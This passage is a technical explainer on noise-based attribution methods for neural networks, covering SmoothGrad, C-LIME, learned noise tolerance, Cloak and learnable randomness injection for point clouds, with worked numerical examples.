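# Learned noise as an explanation of neural networks: ranking input points and perturbation directions

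## Explaining a prediction by adding noise to its input

Noise-based explanation techniques find which parts of an input a neural network's prediction depends on. They add random numbers to the input, or to signals inside the network, and measure how the output changes. In the older techniques, a person sets the amount of noise beforehand. In others, a training procedure learns how much noise each part of the input can take before the prediction gets worse, and the parts that can take only a little noise rank as important.

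In particle physics, for example, charged particles from a collision fly outwards through a detector and leave hits, which are recorded positions. Miao, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Geometric Deep Learning via Learnable Randomness Injection*, prepared a dataset of 3,241 collision events, with about 109 hits each on average, and trained classifiers to predict whether an event contains the decay of a Z boson into two muons. A physicist who gets a confident "yes" will want to know which hits the prediction depends on. This matters in practice because real collisions have no labels, so the networks have to learn from simulated ones. If the important hits lie on the muons' tracks, the network has probably learned the physics, but if they lie elsewhere, it may have learned a quirk of the simulator.

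This kind of input is a point cloud, a set of points that each have coordinates and sometimes other features. The physicist is asking for an attribution, which scores each part of the input, here each hit, by how much it matters to the prediction. Many attribution methods rely on perturbation, which means deliberately changing the input to see how the output changes. A post hoc method explains an already trained classifier without changing it. A self-interpretable model is trained to produce an explanation along with its prediction.

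### Gaussian noise, with one ellipse in numbers

Gaussian noise displaces a point by random amounts that follow a bell curve, so small displacements are common and large ones rare. Its variance is the average squared displacement from the mean, and the square root of the variance, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of a displacement. When a point moves in several coordinates at once, a covariance matrix Σ describes the noise. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. N(0, Σ) denotes Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ. N(0, σI), where I is the identity matrix, has the same variance σ in every direction.

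Suppose the noise added to a hit in a plane, measured in millimetres, has a covariance matrix with rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). Each coordinate has variance 2.5, and the positive covariance of 1.5 means that a shift to the right tends to come with a shift upwards. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it stretches. This matrix sends (1, 1) to (4, 4) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its eigenvalues are 4 and 1. For a covariance matrix, the eigenvalues are the variances along the eigenvectors, so the noise has a standard deviation of 2 mm along the rising diagonal and 1 mm across it. Its one-standard-deviation contour is an ellipse tilted by 45 degrees, with half-axes of 2 mm and 1 mm, and about 39 per cent of displacements land inside it.

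The determinant of a covariance matrix is the product of its eigenvalues, here 4. It measures the overall size of the noise, and the ellipse has an area of π√4, or about 6.3 square millimetres. Round noise with variance 2 in every direction also has determinant 4, so the determinant does not determine the noise's shape. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random draw is, and for Gaussian noise in a given number of dimensions it depends only on the determinant. In two dimensions it equals ln(2πe) + ½ ln|Σ|, where |Σ| is the determinant, or about 3.53 for both the ellipse and the circle.

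The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero only when the two are the same. Each eigenvalue λ of Σ contributes ½(λ/σ − 1 − ln(λ/σ)) to the divergence between N(0, Σ) and the round noise N(0, σI). With σ = 4, the long axis of the ellipse contributes nothing because its variance is 4, and the short axis contributes about 0.32. Any direction in which the variance of the noise is smaller or larger than σ therefore adds to the divergence.

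### Noise that smooths a gradient

An image classifier computes a score for each class. The gradient of a score gives, for each input value, how fast the score changes when that value changes a little. A sensitivity map shows the gradient as an image. These maps tend to look grainy, with bright pixels scattered where a person sees nothing of interest.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggested that the grain comes from the slopes themselves. They moved a picture a very short way towards a slightly noisy copy of itself. A person could not tell the two ends apart, and the network classified every picture in between correctly, yet the slopes for a single pixel swung widely along the way. An average over the neighbourhood should then be more informative than the slope at one exact spot. SmoothGrad, their method, adds noise to the input n times, computes the gradient for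 each noisy copy and takes the mean:

SmoothGrad(x) = average of ∇f(x + ε) over n draws of ε from N(0, s²I)

Here f is the class score, ∇f is its gradient and s is the standard deviation of the noise. Smilkov and colleagues recommended setting s to 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values, and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They chose both figures by looking at pictures, because they had no ground truth for a correct map, and they noted that the ideal noise level depends on the input. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings, 5 to 20 per cent and about 50 samples, based on its own example pictures and the 2017 recommendation.

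In the limit of many samples, SmoothGrad computes exactly the gradient of a blurred version of the classifier, where s sets the amount of blur. This is because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so the mean gradient over the noisy copies equals the gradient of their mean score.

It is less clear whether the blurred map is also more accurate. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, pasted handwritten digits onto randomly chosen photographs, so the evidence for each class had to lie in the digit. The localisation score, which measures how well a map falls on the digit, was 0.73 for the plain gradient and 0.83 for SmoothGrad. The score for faithfulness to the network's behaviour hardly changed, from 0.341 to 0.347, with a spread of about 0.16. They also found that noise at the recommended level is large enough to carry inputs across the decision boundary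 and markedly lower the classifier's accuracy, which does not fit well with the idea that SmoothGrad merely averages out small local fluctuations. They think the mechanism behind the improvement is still not well understood.

### Noise that probes a model through a linear fit

Another approach uses only the classifier's outputs, without gradients. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the classifier near that input. LIME randomly deletes words from a text or greys out patches of an image, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a linear model with few terms to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The model's coefficients are the attribution. The explanation is meant to match the classifier near the original input, but it may be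 wrong further away.

One can shift the position of a detector hit, but one cannot delete the position and keep the hit. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a variant of LIME for continuous inputs that they call C-LIME. It draws copies of the input from a Gaussian centred on the original and fits a linear function to the outputs by least squares. They left out LIME's limit on the number of terms, and also its weighting, since the Gaussian already places most copies near the original.

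SmoothGrad uses the network's derivatives and C-LIME treats the network as a closed box, yet Agarwal and colleagues proved that the two give the same explanation in expectation, that is, as the number of noisy copies grows without limit. If both draw their copies a from the same Gaussian N(x, Σ), both converge to

Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a)),

where cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of the output with each input value. The proof is short. The slopes of a least-squares line are the covariance between inputs and output, divided by the covariance of the inputs, and that is the expression above. A standard identity for Gaussian variables, Stein's lemma, gives cov(a, f(a)) = Σ E[∇f(a)], with E for the expected value. Dividing by Σ leaves the mean gradient, which is SmoothGrad. The result holds for any invertible Σ, so it covers tilted ellipses as well as round noise.

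In practice, both explanations are computed from a finite number of copies. Agarwal and colleagues tested small networks on a simulated dataset, on bankruptcies of Polish companies and on online shopping sessions, and about 100 copies were enough for the two explanations to converge. These inputs had at most 15 features. In their theory, the number of copies that C-LIME needs grows somewhat faster than the number of features, while the number SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so the two methods would differ much more on a large image than on these datasets. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) extends the idea to more methods and treats each as a simple model fitted to the classifier, with its own neighbourhood and measure of error.

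If a user runs SmoothGrad and C-LIME with the same noise and both mark the same hits as important, their agreement doesn't independently confirm the result, because the two methods were bound to agree. The answer could still change with Σ, which the user chose.

### How much the answer depends on the noise level

A toy function shows how the ranking of inputs can depend on the noise level. Let f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5x₁ + 0.1 sin(10x₂), and explain its value at the origin. The plain gradient is 0.5 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so x₂ ranks higher. Averaging the gradient over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s leaves the slope for x₁ at 0.5 and multiplies the slope for x₂ by e^(−50s²). At s = 0.1 the slope for x₂ is 0.61, so x₂ still ranks higher, but at s = 0.2 it is 0.14 and x₁ ranks higher. Both rankings are correct for the distances their noise levels cover, because the influence of x₂ is strong over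 short distances and cancels out over longer ones. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) describes the general effect as a band-pass filter, since taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in the function and Gaussian averaging removes the most rapid part of it. The noise level determines which variation remains.

Image classifiers behave similarly. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, computed SmoothGrad maps for 1,735 ImageNet pictures at a noise level of 0.2 and compared them with maps at 0.1 and 0.3. The maps changed a lot for two standard networks, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, but much less for versions of the same networks that had gone through adversarial training, which makes a classifier resist small pixel changes. For GoogLeNet, the average rank correlation between maps at different noise levels was 2.5 times as high after adversarial training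 as before. This is to be expected if SmoothGrad explains a blurred classifier, since blurring alters a smooth function less than a jagged one. The experiment measures only how similar the maps are to one another, so it does not show which noise level is right, and Bansal and colleagues did not claim that it did. They object that people choose the level by rule of thumb and then read the map as if the choice had made no difference.

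Agarwal and colleagues proved that two nearby inputs receive similar explanations, and that this guarantee strengthens as s grows. But more noise also blurs the classifier more, so the explanation fits the original classifier less closely. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) treats this as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. In images, large noise can also push pixel values past their fixed minimum or maximum. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that the usual rule, which sets s to 20 per cent of the range, does this with a probability as high as 12.6 per cent, and that these impossible values add noise to the map.

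### Letting training choose the noise

So far the only choice has been a single number, the noise level. SmoothGrad applies the same level to every pixel, and a user who follows the standard advice also applies it to every picture, although Smilkov and colleagues observed that the best level varies between inputs. But for a point cloud, the noise covariance matrix of each hit in three dimensions has six free entries, so an event with 109 hits has more than 650. The equivalence result allows these entries to take almost any values, and there are too many to set by eye.

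Bykov and colleagues offer a somewhat more principled way to choose the noise level. Their method adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input, and they advise raising it until the classifier has lost about 5 per cent of its accuracy above chance level. This sets one noise level for the whole network, but the same principle of choosing noise by its effect on predictions can apply to each part of an input separately. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe an earlier method by Schulz and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise to the signals inside an image network and adjusts the variance at each location to suppress as much information as possible while preserving the prediction. The noise scale at each location is then the attribution. Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI), which Miao and colleagues introduced with the collision data, trains a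 network to output a covariance matrix for every point.

In SmoothGrad and C-LIME, the noise is a setting, and the explanation is a set of slopes that depends on it. In LRI, the noise itself is the explanation. Its size at a hit ranks that hit against the others, and the long axis of its ellipse marks the direction in which moving the hit degrades the prediction least.

Users still have to make some choices when the noise is learned. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they list the distribution of the perturbations among five choices that define a method and that a study should report. Training only for accurate prediction would shrink the noise to nothing, so a penalty is needed to pull the noise back towards a reference level. In LRI, this penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from round noise N(0, σI). The user must set the variance σ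 and the weight β of the penalty relative to accurate prediction.

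## Importance as the amount of noise an input can tolerate

The noise tolerance of a part of an input is the amount of random noise it can take at a given cost in prediction quality. A part with low tolerance counts as important. To turn this into a number, let f be the network's output, x the input and s_i the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on feature i. Noise on that feature alone changes the output by a root-mean-square amount

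C(s_i) = √E[(f(x + noise) − f(x))²],

and the tolerance of feature i at a budget c is the largest s_i that keeps C at or below c. When several features receive noise at once they share the budget, and some rule has to divide it between them. A common rule makes the total entropy of the noise as large as possible. For independent Gaussian noise this means maximising the sum of the ln s_i.

Two older notions of a feature's importance are based on the gradient, which gives the effect of an infinitesimal change in the feature, and on removal, which measures the effect of replacing the feature with a neutral value, such as zero or grey. With noise, the size of the change is adjustable.

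### Gradient, removal and noise on small functions

For a linear function, noise tolerance gives no information beyond the gradient. If f = 3x₁ + x₂, adding noise with standard deviation s to x₁ changes the output with standard deviation 3s, while adding it to x₂ changes the output with standard deviation s, so x₂ tolerates three times as much noise. The entropy rule gives the same ratio, because the best way to divide the noise is to have each feature contribute equally to the squared change in output. Removing features can rank them differently even in this case, because the effect of removal also depends on how far a feature is from its neutral value.

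The notions differ more when a unit saturates, meaning its input is so large that increasing it further has no effect. An example is f = min(x₁, 1) + 0.2x₂ at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, with zero as the neutral value.

| Measure | x₁ (saturated) | x₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 | 0.2 | x₂ |
| Change in output on removal | 1 | 0.2 | x₁ |
| Noise tolerance at c = 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | x₂ |
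| Noise tolerance at c = 0.4 | 1.21 | 2.00 | x₁ |

The gradient assigns x₁ no importance, although removing x₁ would cut the output by half or more. Adding noise does reveal its importance, because noise with a standard deviation of 0.67 pushes x₁ below 1 in about 7 per cent of draws. But the noise ranking depends on the budget, agreeing with the gradient ranking below about c = 0.16 and with the removal ranking above that. A noise ranking is therefore incomplete unless its budget is stated, just as a SmoothGrad map is incomplete without its noise level.

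Redundancy causes a different difficulty. Let f = 1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂), with each input clipped to the range from 0 to 1, so that the output is 1 whenever either input is 1. At the point (1, 1), both gradients are zero, and removing either input alone doesn't change the output. Adding noise to only one input doesn't change it either, so each input has unlimited tolerance when tested separately. The output falls only when noise lowers both inputs in the same draw.

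The entropy rule favours unequal noise on the two inputs. If 5 is the largest standard deviation allowed, a budget of 0.1 permits 5 on one input and 0.21 on the other, which gives a higher sum of logarithms than equal noise of 0.46 on each. The learned noise then marks one input as highly important and the other as irrelevant, although they play identical roles. Which input is marked as important depends on the starting values of the optimisation. The rule handles other forms of redundancy better. For f = min(x₁ + x₂, 1) at the same point, the gradients and the effects of removing either input alone are again zero, but the rule gives both inputs a standard deviation of 0.47. A low tolerance is thus good evidence that the prediction depends on a feature, given the noise on the others, but a high tolerance may only mean that another feature can replace it.

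Noise tolerance also differs from attribution methods whose scores are complete and linear. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline prediction. Linearity means that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that such scores can be no better than random guessing for deciding whether a prediction is sensitive to a feature, where sensitivity means the average response to a chosen distribution of perturbations. This result does not apply to noise tolerance, which measures the response to a distribution of perturbations directly. However, noise tolerance uses the squared change in the output, which is the same whether the output rises or falls, so a user cannot tell from a low tolerance which way to move the feature.

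### One noise level per word, pixel or point

A sentence enters a language model as a series of embeddings, which are vectors that stand for its words. Each layer then computes a hidden state, a list of numbers that later layers build on. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP*, measured how much noise each word's embedding can take before a hidden state changes. The noise on word i is N(0, s_i²I), with a single s_i for the whole embedding. For one sentence x and one hidden state Φ(x), they minimise

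L(s₁, …, s_n) = E‖Φ(x + ε) − Φ(x)‖² / v − βK Σ ln s_i,

where ε is the noise on all n words, v is the variance of the hidden state across inputs, K is the length of an embedding and β is the penalty weight. The first term grows when the noise disturbs the hidden state. The second term falls as the noise grows, since K ln s_i is, up to a constant, the entropy of the noise on word i. Their illustration is the sentence "It is very funny!", where "It" should end up with a large s_i and "funny" with a small one.

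Dividing by v makes layers comparable. If one layer's outputs were ten times larger and the next layer compensated, the gradient of the hidden state would grow tenfold, but the first term of L would not change. Guan and colleagues show a network in which the gradient method highlights the third layer only because its parameters are large.

The clearest test uses a task with a known structure. A network was trained to reverse sequences of the letters a, b, c and d, which it did with 81.21 per cent accuracy. At each output step, the last hidden layer should depend on the letters just written and on the part of the input that comes next in reverse order. In a visual comparison, with no numerical score, the learned noise levels show this pattern clearly, gradients and an older perturbation method show it less clearly, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards through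 the network, does not show it.

They varied the strength of a penalty on the network's weights in tests on film reviews. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer of a small Transformer retained only the word "rare" from an example sentence, and at half that strength it also retained "charm". They took this as a sign that the penalty was too strong. They found that BERT, a pre-trained language model, relied on words such as "film" and "comedy", while three models without pre-training relied mostly on words such as "and" and "the". BERT was also the most accurate, at 93 per cent compared with 82 to 85 per cent for the other three. These findings are consistent with each other, but there is no independent record of which words the models used.

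Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, applied nearly the same objective to images, with one noise level per pixel. To set the budget, they first measured how much a small fixed amount of noise disturbed a layer, then adjusted the penalty weight until the learned noise caused a set multiple of that disturbance. Noise levels from different layers and networks then correspond to a similar disturbance relative to this baseline.

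Ma and colleagues also addressed redundancy. A network may ignore a pixel because it is irrelevant, or because its neighbours have almost the same colour. They train a second network, a decoder, to reconstruct the image from the hidden layer. If a pixel tolerates a lot of noise but the decoder still recovers it well, its content has reached the layer through other pixels. In the function where either input suffices, a similar check could show that the input with all the noise duplicates the other, provided the two vary together in the data.

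*Verifiability and Predictability* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2019) learned one noise level for each point in a point cloud, the same in all three coordinates, and ranked points with low noise entropy as important. It used the results to compare network designs. Its measures include the gap in average entropy between background points and points on the object, and how much the ranking changes when the object is rotated by a random angle. These measures assume that the noise levels correctly show where the network attends, so they can't also be evidence that the noise levels do so. *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (2022) later used the per-pixel version to study how a small network learns from a larger one.

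### Cloak: one noise map for a whole task

Noise tolerance also has a use in privacy. Someone who sends a portrait to an online service that detects smiles also sends the colour of their hair and whether they wear glasses. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, introduced Cloak, which finds the pixels that the service needs and hides the rest. It keeps the classifier fixed and learns a standard deviation s_i for each pixel i by minimising

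L = −ln((1/n) Σ s_i²) + w · E[cross-entropy of the classifier on x + r],

where r is the noise, n is the number of pixel values and w weighs accuracy against noise, so it acts as an inverse penalty weight. Cross-entropy is the standard classification loss, which is large when the classifier gives the true class a low probability. The expectation runs over the noise and over the whole training set, so the result is one map of standard deviations for all images. Cloak caps every s_i at a maximum M, which Mireshghallah and colleagues set to 5 for the portraits and 1.5 for their other datasets. Without a cap, a few pixels could take on ever more noise and lower the loss at the expense of the others.

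The first term of Cloak's loss is the logarithm of an average, whereas Guan and colleagues use a sum of logarithms, and the difference affects the ranking. Suppose the classification loss rises by 1 for each unit of noise variance on pixel A and by 4 for each unit on pixel B. Under a sum of logarithms, the best solution gives B a quarter of A's variance. Every feature gets some noise, because ln s_i falls without limit as s_i approaches zero. In Cloak's loss, an extra unit of variance lowers the first term by the same amount on either pixel, so all the noise goes to A until A reaches the cap.

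This fits Mireshghallah and colleagues' observation that most values in the trained map are close to 0 or M. They keep the pixels whose standard deviation is below a threshold and suppress the rest, and changing the threshold has little effect on which pixels remain. The map is therefore closer to a selection of pixels than a graded ranking, at least under this loss.

Mireshghallah and colleagues give two reasons for not using the noise itself to suppress pixels. A noisy pixel may still leak some information, and large noise can produce images unlike anything the classifier was trained on, which lowers its accuracy. Replacing the pixels with black has the second problem too. They therefore run another optimisation to find a constant value for each suppressed pixel that keeps the classifier accurate. In smile detection, these constants gave slightly better accuracy than noise at the same number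 of suppressed pixels. The problem of unnatural images also affects noise tolerance as a measure of importance. A pixel may appear important because the classifier handles unnatural values badly, even if the pixel's ordinary variation hardly matters.

Across three image datasets, Cloak reduced the estimated information that the transmitted image carries about the original by 85.01 per cent, with an accuracy loss of 1.42 per cent. At the same reduction in information, it kept accuracy much higher than adding equal noise to all pixels did. So it matters where the noise goes, although training had optimised the map for the quantity used in this comparison.

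The tests with an adversary come closer to checking what information the selected pixels contain. When Cloak suppressed 95.6 per cent of the features, the accuracy of existing classifiers for glasses and black hair fell to about 50 per cent, the level of guessing, while smile detection lost 5.16 per cent. Adversaries who retrained their classifiers on the suppressed images did better. Cloak had to suppress 98.3 per cent of the features to reduce them to guessing, and smile detection fell to 78.9 per cent. Some of the pixels that matter for detecting a smile evidently also carry information about the rest of the face.

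Mireshghallah and colleagues also learned a map on one network and applied it to a different network trained for the same task. With a third of the features suppressed, the second network detected smiles with 91.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.8 per cent originally. They attribute this to networks learning similar patterns for the same task. However, a map that transfers so well may describe the task more than the particular classifier, which is a drawback if the map is meant to explain that classifier.

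### Separate optimisation or a noise generator

Cloak's single map works only if each feature means the same thing in every input. This is roughly true of portraits with the face in the same place, but the tenth hit in one collision does not correspond to the tenth hit in another. Each point cloud therefore needs its own noise levels. Guan and colleagues find such levels for sentences by running a separate optimisation on each input. LRI instead trains a noise generator, a network that takes any input and outputs the noise for each of its parts. None of the studies of words, pixels and points above tested a generator, so a comparison has to rest on how the two procedures work.

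Optimising the noise separately for each input needs no training set of explanations, but it runs the classifier many times per input, with new noise in each step. This is practical for a handful of sentences but takes a lot of computation for a million collision events. A generator needs heavy computation only during training, after which it produces the noise levels for a new event in a single pass.

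The two also differ in stability. When two inputs are redundant, optimisations with different starting values can select different ones. A trained generator gives the same result for the same event, and usually similar results for similar events, because it uses the same weights for all of them. But its choice between redundant inputs is still arbitrary, and a generator retrained from different starting weights may select the other input throughout. Detecting this requires training several generators and comparing their rankings.

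Optimising the noise separately for each input can overfit to the noise samples used, or to a narrow quirk of the classifier around that input. Using more samples reduces the first problem. The second is arguably something a post hoc explanation should include, since the quirk is part of the classifier. A generator can overfit to its training events. If the important hits are usually near the centre of the detector, it may learn to put little noise there, and may still do so for an unusual event in which the classifier relies on hits elsewhere. This can be checked by starting from the generator's outputs for some events and optimising the noise further for those events alone. If the loss drops a lot, the generator's noise was poorly fitted to them.

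### Whether each image needs its own noise level

A simpler kind of adaptation uses the same noise level for every pixel in an image but lets that level vary between images. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested it as part of Reveal-IG. This method builds on Integrated Gradients, which moves in a straight line from a blank image to the real one and adds up each pixel's contribution to the change in the class score. Reveal-IG instead moves from a broad noise distribution that carries no information about the image to a narrow Gaussian centred on the image. Each pixel receives its share of the change in the expected score along the way.

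The user has to choose the standard deviation at the end of the path. In the adaptive version, a binary search between 1/256 and 1 looks for the largest value at which the average score of the target class stays at or above 95 per cent of its clean value. It estimates the average from 10 noisy copies. This is a noise tolerance for the image as a whole. Murphy and Shrestha compared it with six fixed values on a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, and these are three of the seven rows of results, with higher values better in every column:

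| Noise at the end of the path | Insertion and deletion, all evidence | Insertion and deletion, positive evidence | Share of attribution on the object | Match with score changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 1/256 | 0.104 | 0.124 | 0.537 | 0.035 |
| Fixed, 0.25 | 0.196 | 0.234 | 0.596 | 0.080 |
| Adaptive | 0.191 | 0.219 | 0.609 | 0.067 |

Insertion restores pixels in order of their rank, deletion blurs them in that order, and both track the class score. The last column correlates the summed attribution of random groups of pixels with the change in score when those pixels are removed. The fixed level of 0.25 scores best on three of the four measures, and the adaptive level has the highest share of attribution on the object of all seven settings. The 95 per cent confidence intervals of the two are clearly separate only in the last column. The fixed level also had an advantage because it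 was the best of six on the same images, while the adaptive rule had a single threshold of 95 per cent. Still, the adaptive rule's extra search did not generally improve on one well-chosen fixed level, and both did far better than a very small noise level.

Murphy and Shrestha's stopping rule may be part of the reason. It limits the change in the average score, while Guan and colleagues limit the average squared change. For a linear function, noise raises the score as often as it lowers it, so the average does not change and the search runs to its upper limit however steep the function is. In the saturated example, noise on x₂ alone would never break the 95 per cent rule, although x₂ has the larger gradient. The rule responds to the curvature of the score and can miss sensitivity where the score is linear. A rule based on the squared change might choose other noise levels, but Murphy and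 Shrestha did not test one.

An earlier experiment found the opposite. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, argue that each image should have its own noise level because the regions in which a network behaves linearly differ in size between inputs. Their method, SmoothTaylor, works like SmoothGrad but multiplies each gradient by the displacement before averaging. They score its maps by replacing the highest-ranked regions with random pixels and measuring the area under the curve of the class score as it falls, where a smaller area is better. On DenseNet121, using a separate noise level for each image gave an area of 19.55, compared with 21.19 for the best constant level with the same number of samples.

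However, their search chose each image's noise level by minimising that same area, so an improvement was almost certain. When they chose the levels to maximise smoothness instead, the maps did become smoother, but the area rose to 22.14, worse than with the constant levels they had recommended. The search is also slow, because each trial of a noise level requires running the classifier 1,500 times on altered images, and one image can take up to 20 rounds of trials.

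A noise level that a classifier tolerates is therefore not necessarily a good level for explaining it. Anyone who adapts the noise to each input should compare the result with a well-chosen fixed level, using measures that played no part in the adaptation. This applies to noise generators too, but the negative result from Reveal-IG does not directly apply to them. Reveal-IG uses one noise level per image, and its explanation still consists of gradients. A generator varies the amount of noise within an input, and the ranking comes from those differences. Doubling the noise on every hit in a collision would not change the ranking.

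## Learning a separate noise distribution for each point

Miao and colleagues built two versions of LRI, which differ in how the noise disturbs a point in a point cloud. LRI-Bernoulli deletes the point at random to test existence importance, which is how much a prediction depends on the point being present. LRI-Gaussian shifts the point a random distance to test location importance, which is how much the prediction depends on where the point lies.

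A point can have high existence importance but no location importance. Suppose a classifier predicts whether a molecule contains chlorine, and each atom comes with its coordinates and a label for its element. Deleting the only chlorine atom changes the answer, but moving it doesn't, because the label moves with it. LRI-Gaussian doesn't change the labels or the number of atoms, so it would rank this atom level with the irrelevant ones.

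Shifting a hit can also matter when deleting it does not. For example, if a classifier raises an alarm when any detector hit lies outside a certain circle, and all of an event's hits are inside, deleting a hit near the edge has no effect, but a small shift could move it outside. In the search for Z bosons, both deletion and shifts matter, because a muon's hits must be present and lie on a track with the right curvature.

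### Random masks before LRI

*PointMask* (Asgari Taghanaki, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) puts a small network in front of a point cloud classifier. For each point, the network outputs the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. PointMask draws a score from this Gaussian, maps it to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid, subtracts a threshold t and sets negative results to zero. It then multiplies the point's coordinates by the resulting mask value. A Kullback-Leibler penalty pulls each point's score distribution towards a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. A point whose score follows that distribution gets a mask of zero in half of all draws at t = 0.5, and in about 92 per cent of draws at t = 0.8.

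Multiplying a point's coordinates by zero moves it to the origin instead of deleting it, and multiplying them by a value between 0 and 1 moves it part of the way. At t = 0.5 no mask value can exceed 0.5, so even the points that PointMask keeps move at least halfway to the origin. The mask therefore doesn't separate whether a point is present from where it is. In a collision event, the origin is also a real place, the centre of the collision. Miao and colleagues chose not to mask coordinates in LRI because coordinate values have a physical meaning.

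A variant called PointMap adds three-dimensional Gaussian noise to each point's coordinates, much like LRI-Gaussian. But PointMap also learns the mean of the noise, so it can move a point to a new position, whereas the noise in LRI-Gaussian always has mean zero.

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested both variants on a planted shortcut. They added the same letter, made of up to 256 points, to every training object of a class and left the letters out of the test objects. The accuracy of PointNet, a standard point cloud classifier, fell to chance even when the planted pattern was a single point. With 256 planted points, PointMask reached 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 42 per cent for deleting points at random. PointMap did less well against strong patterns, because hiding a letter required shifts so large that they destroyed the object's shape. These results measure accuracy, while the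 paper's evidence that the surviving points are the important ones consists of pictures at several thresholds.

Miao, Liu and Li (2022) introduced LRI's direct predecessor, graph stochastic attention (GSAT), in *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism*. GSAT works on graphs, such as molecules with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. It learns a probability of keeping each edge and uses these probabilities to drop edges at random during training, while a penalty pulls every probability towards a fixed value r, by default 0.7. The probabilities of edges that the classifier needs move towards 1. Many earlier methods instead penalised the size of the selected subgraph. That suits patterns of similar size, but the chemical groups that make a molecule insoluble range from a single chlorine atom to a group with ten carbons.

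To test whether the randomness and the penalty matter, they removed one or both. The test graphs were synthetic, and a small motif in each one determined its class. The scores below are AUCs, the percentage chance that a random edge from the motif ranks above a random edge from elsewhere, so guessing gives 50. GIN and PNA are graph network architectures.

| Version of GSAT | AUC with GIN | AUC with PNA |
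|---|---|---|
| Random edges and penalty | 79.8 | 83.3 |
| Random edges, no penalty | 66.0 | 82.0 |
| Penalty, no randomness | 59.6 | 79.7 |
| Neither | 63.4 | 78.7 |

How much the noise contributes depends on the network. With GIN, the penalty helps only in combination with the randomness. With PNA, the differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, although full GSAT leads by about 8 points on a harder version of the task. *Graph Stochastic Neural Process for Inductive Few-shot Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) uses GSAT outside explanation benchmarks, to fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph from a handful of examples.

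### LRI-Bernoulli

LRI-Bernoulli applies the same idea to points. In the architectures that Miao and colleagues use, each layer updates a list of numbers for every point by combining the lists of neighbouring points, so the generator and the classifier both need a graph. One training step for a cloud of n points runs as follows.

1. Connect each point to its k nearest neighbours. Miao and colleagues use k = 5 on three of their four datasets.
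2. Run the noise generator on the cloud. Its last layer ends in a sigmoid and outputs a keep-probability p_v for each point v.
3. Draw a mask m_v for each point, equal to 1 with probability p_v and 0 otherwise.
4. Remove the points with m_v = 0, together with their edges, and run the classifier on the rest.
5. Update both networks to reduce

L = cross-entropy + (β/n) Σ_v KL(Bern(p_v) ‖ Bern(α)).

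Bern(p) is the distribution of a coin that lands on 1 with probability p, and Bern(α) is the reference noise. The divergence between the two coins is

KL(Bern(p) ‖ Bern(α)) = p ln(p/α) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − α)).

After training, the points with the highest p_v rank as the most important.

Step 3 needs a modification, because a mask that jumps between 0 and 1 gives no useful gradient with respect to p_v. The usual remedy, the Gumbel-softmax or concrete relaxation, draws u uniformly between 0 and 1 and sets

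m_v = sigmoid([ln(p_v/(1 − p_v)) + ln(u/(1 − u))] / τ).

When the temperature τ is close to zero, the mask is almost exactly a coin flip with probability p_v. Miao and colleagues set τ to 1, which gives a much softer mask. A point with p_v = 0.5 gets mask values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so training mostly weakens points instead of deleting them. They multiply the mask into the messages that a point sends to its neighbours. The point's own features could still reach the prediction through the sum that the classifier takes over all points at the end, so an implementation should also mask the point's share of that sum.

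It is possible to work out where the keep-probabilities settle. Assume hard masks and a generator that can set each p_v freely. Let L_in be the average cross-entropy with point v present and L_out the average with it absent, while the masks of the other points vary at random. The expected cross-entropy is p_v L_in + (1 − p_v) L_out, a straight line in p_v. Setting the derivative of the whole loss to zero gives

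ln(p_v/(1 − p_v)) = ln(α/(1 − α)) + (n/β)(L_out − L_in).

The value of p_v settles at α for a point whose removal doesn't change the loss. It settles higher if removal raises the loss, approaching 1 as the rise grows, and below α if the point misleads the classifier. In an event with 109 hits, with α = 0.7 and β = 1, a hit whose removal raises the loss by 0.02 ends at 0.95, and one whose removal raises it by 0.001 ends at 0.72. With β = 0.01, the smallest value that Miao and colleagues tried, even the second hit would end at 0.99999. A small penalty weight therefore puts all useful points so close to 1 that tiny errors in the generator can change their order.

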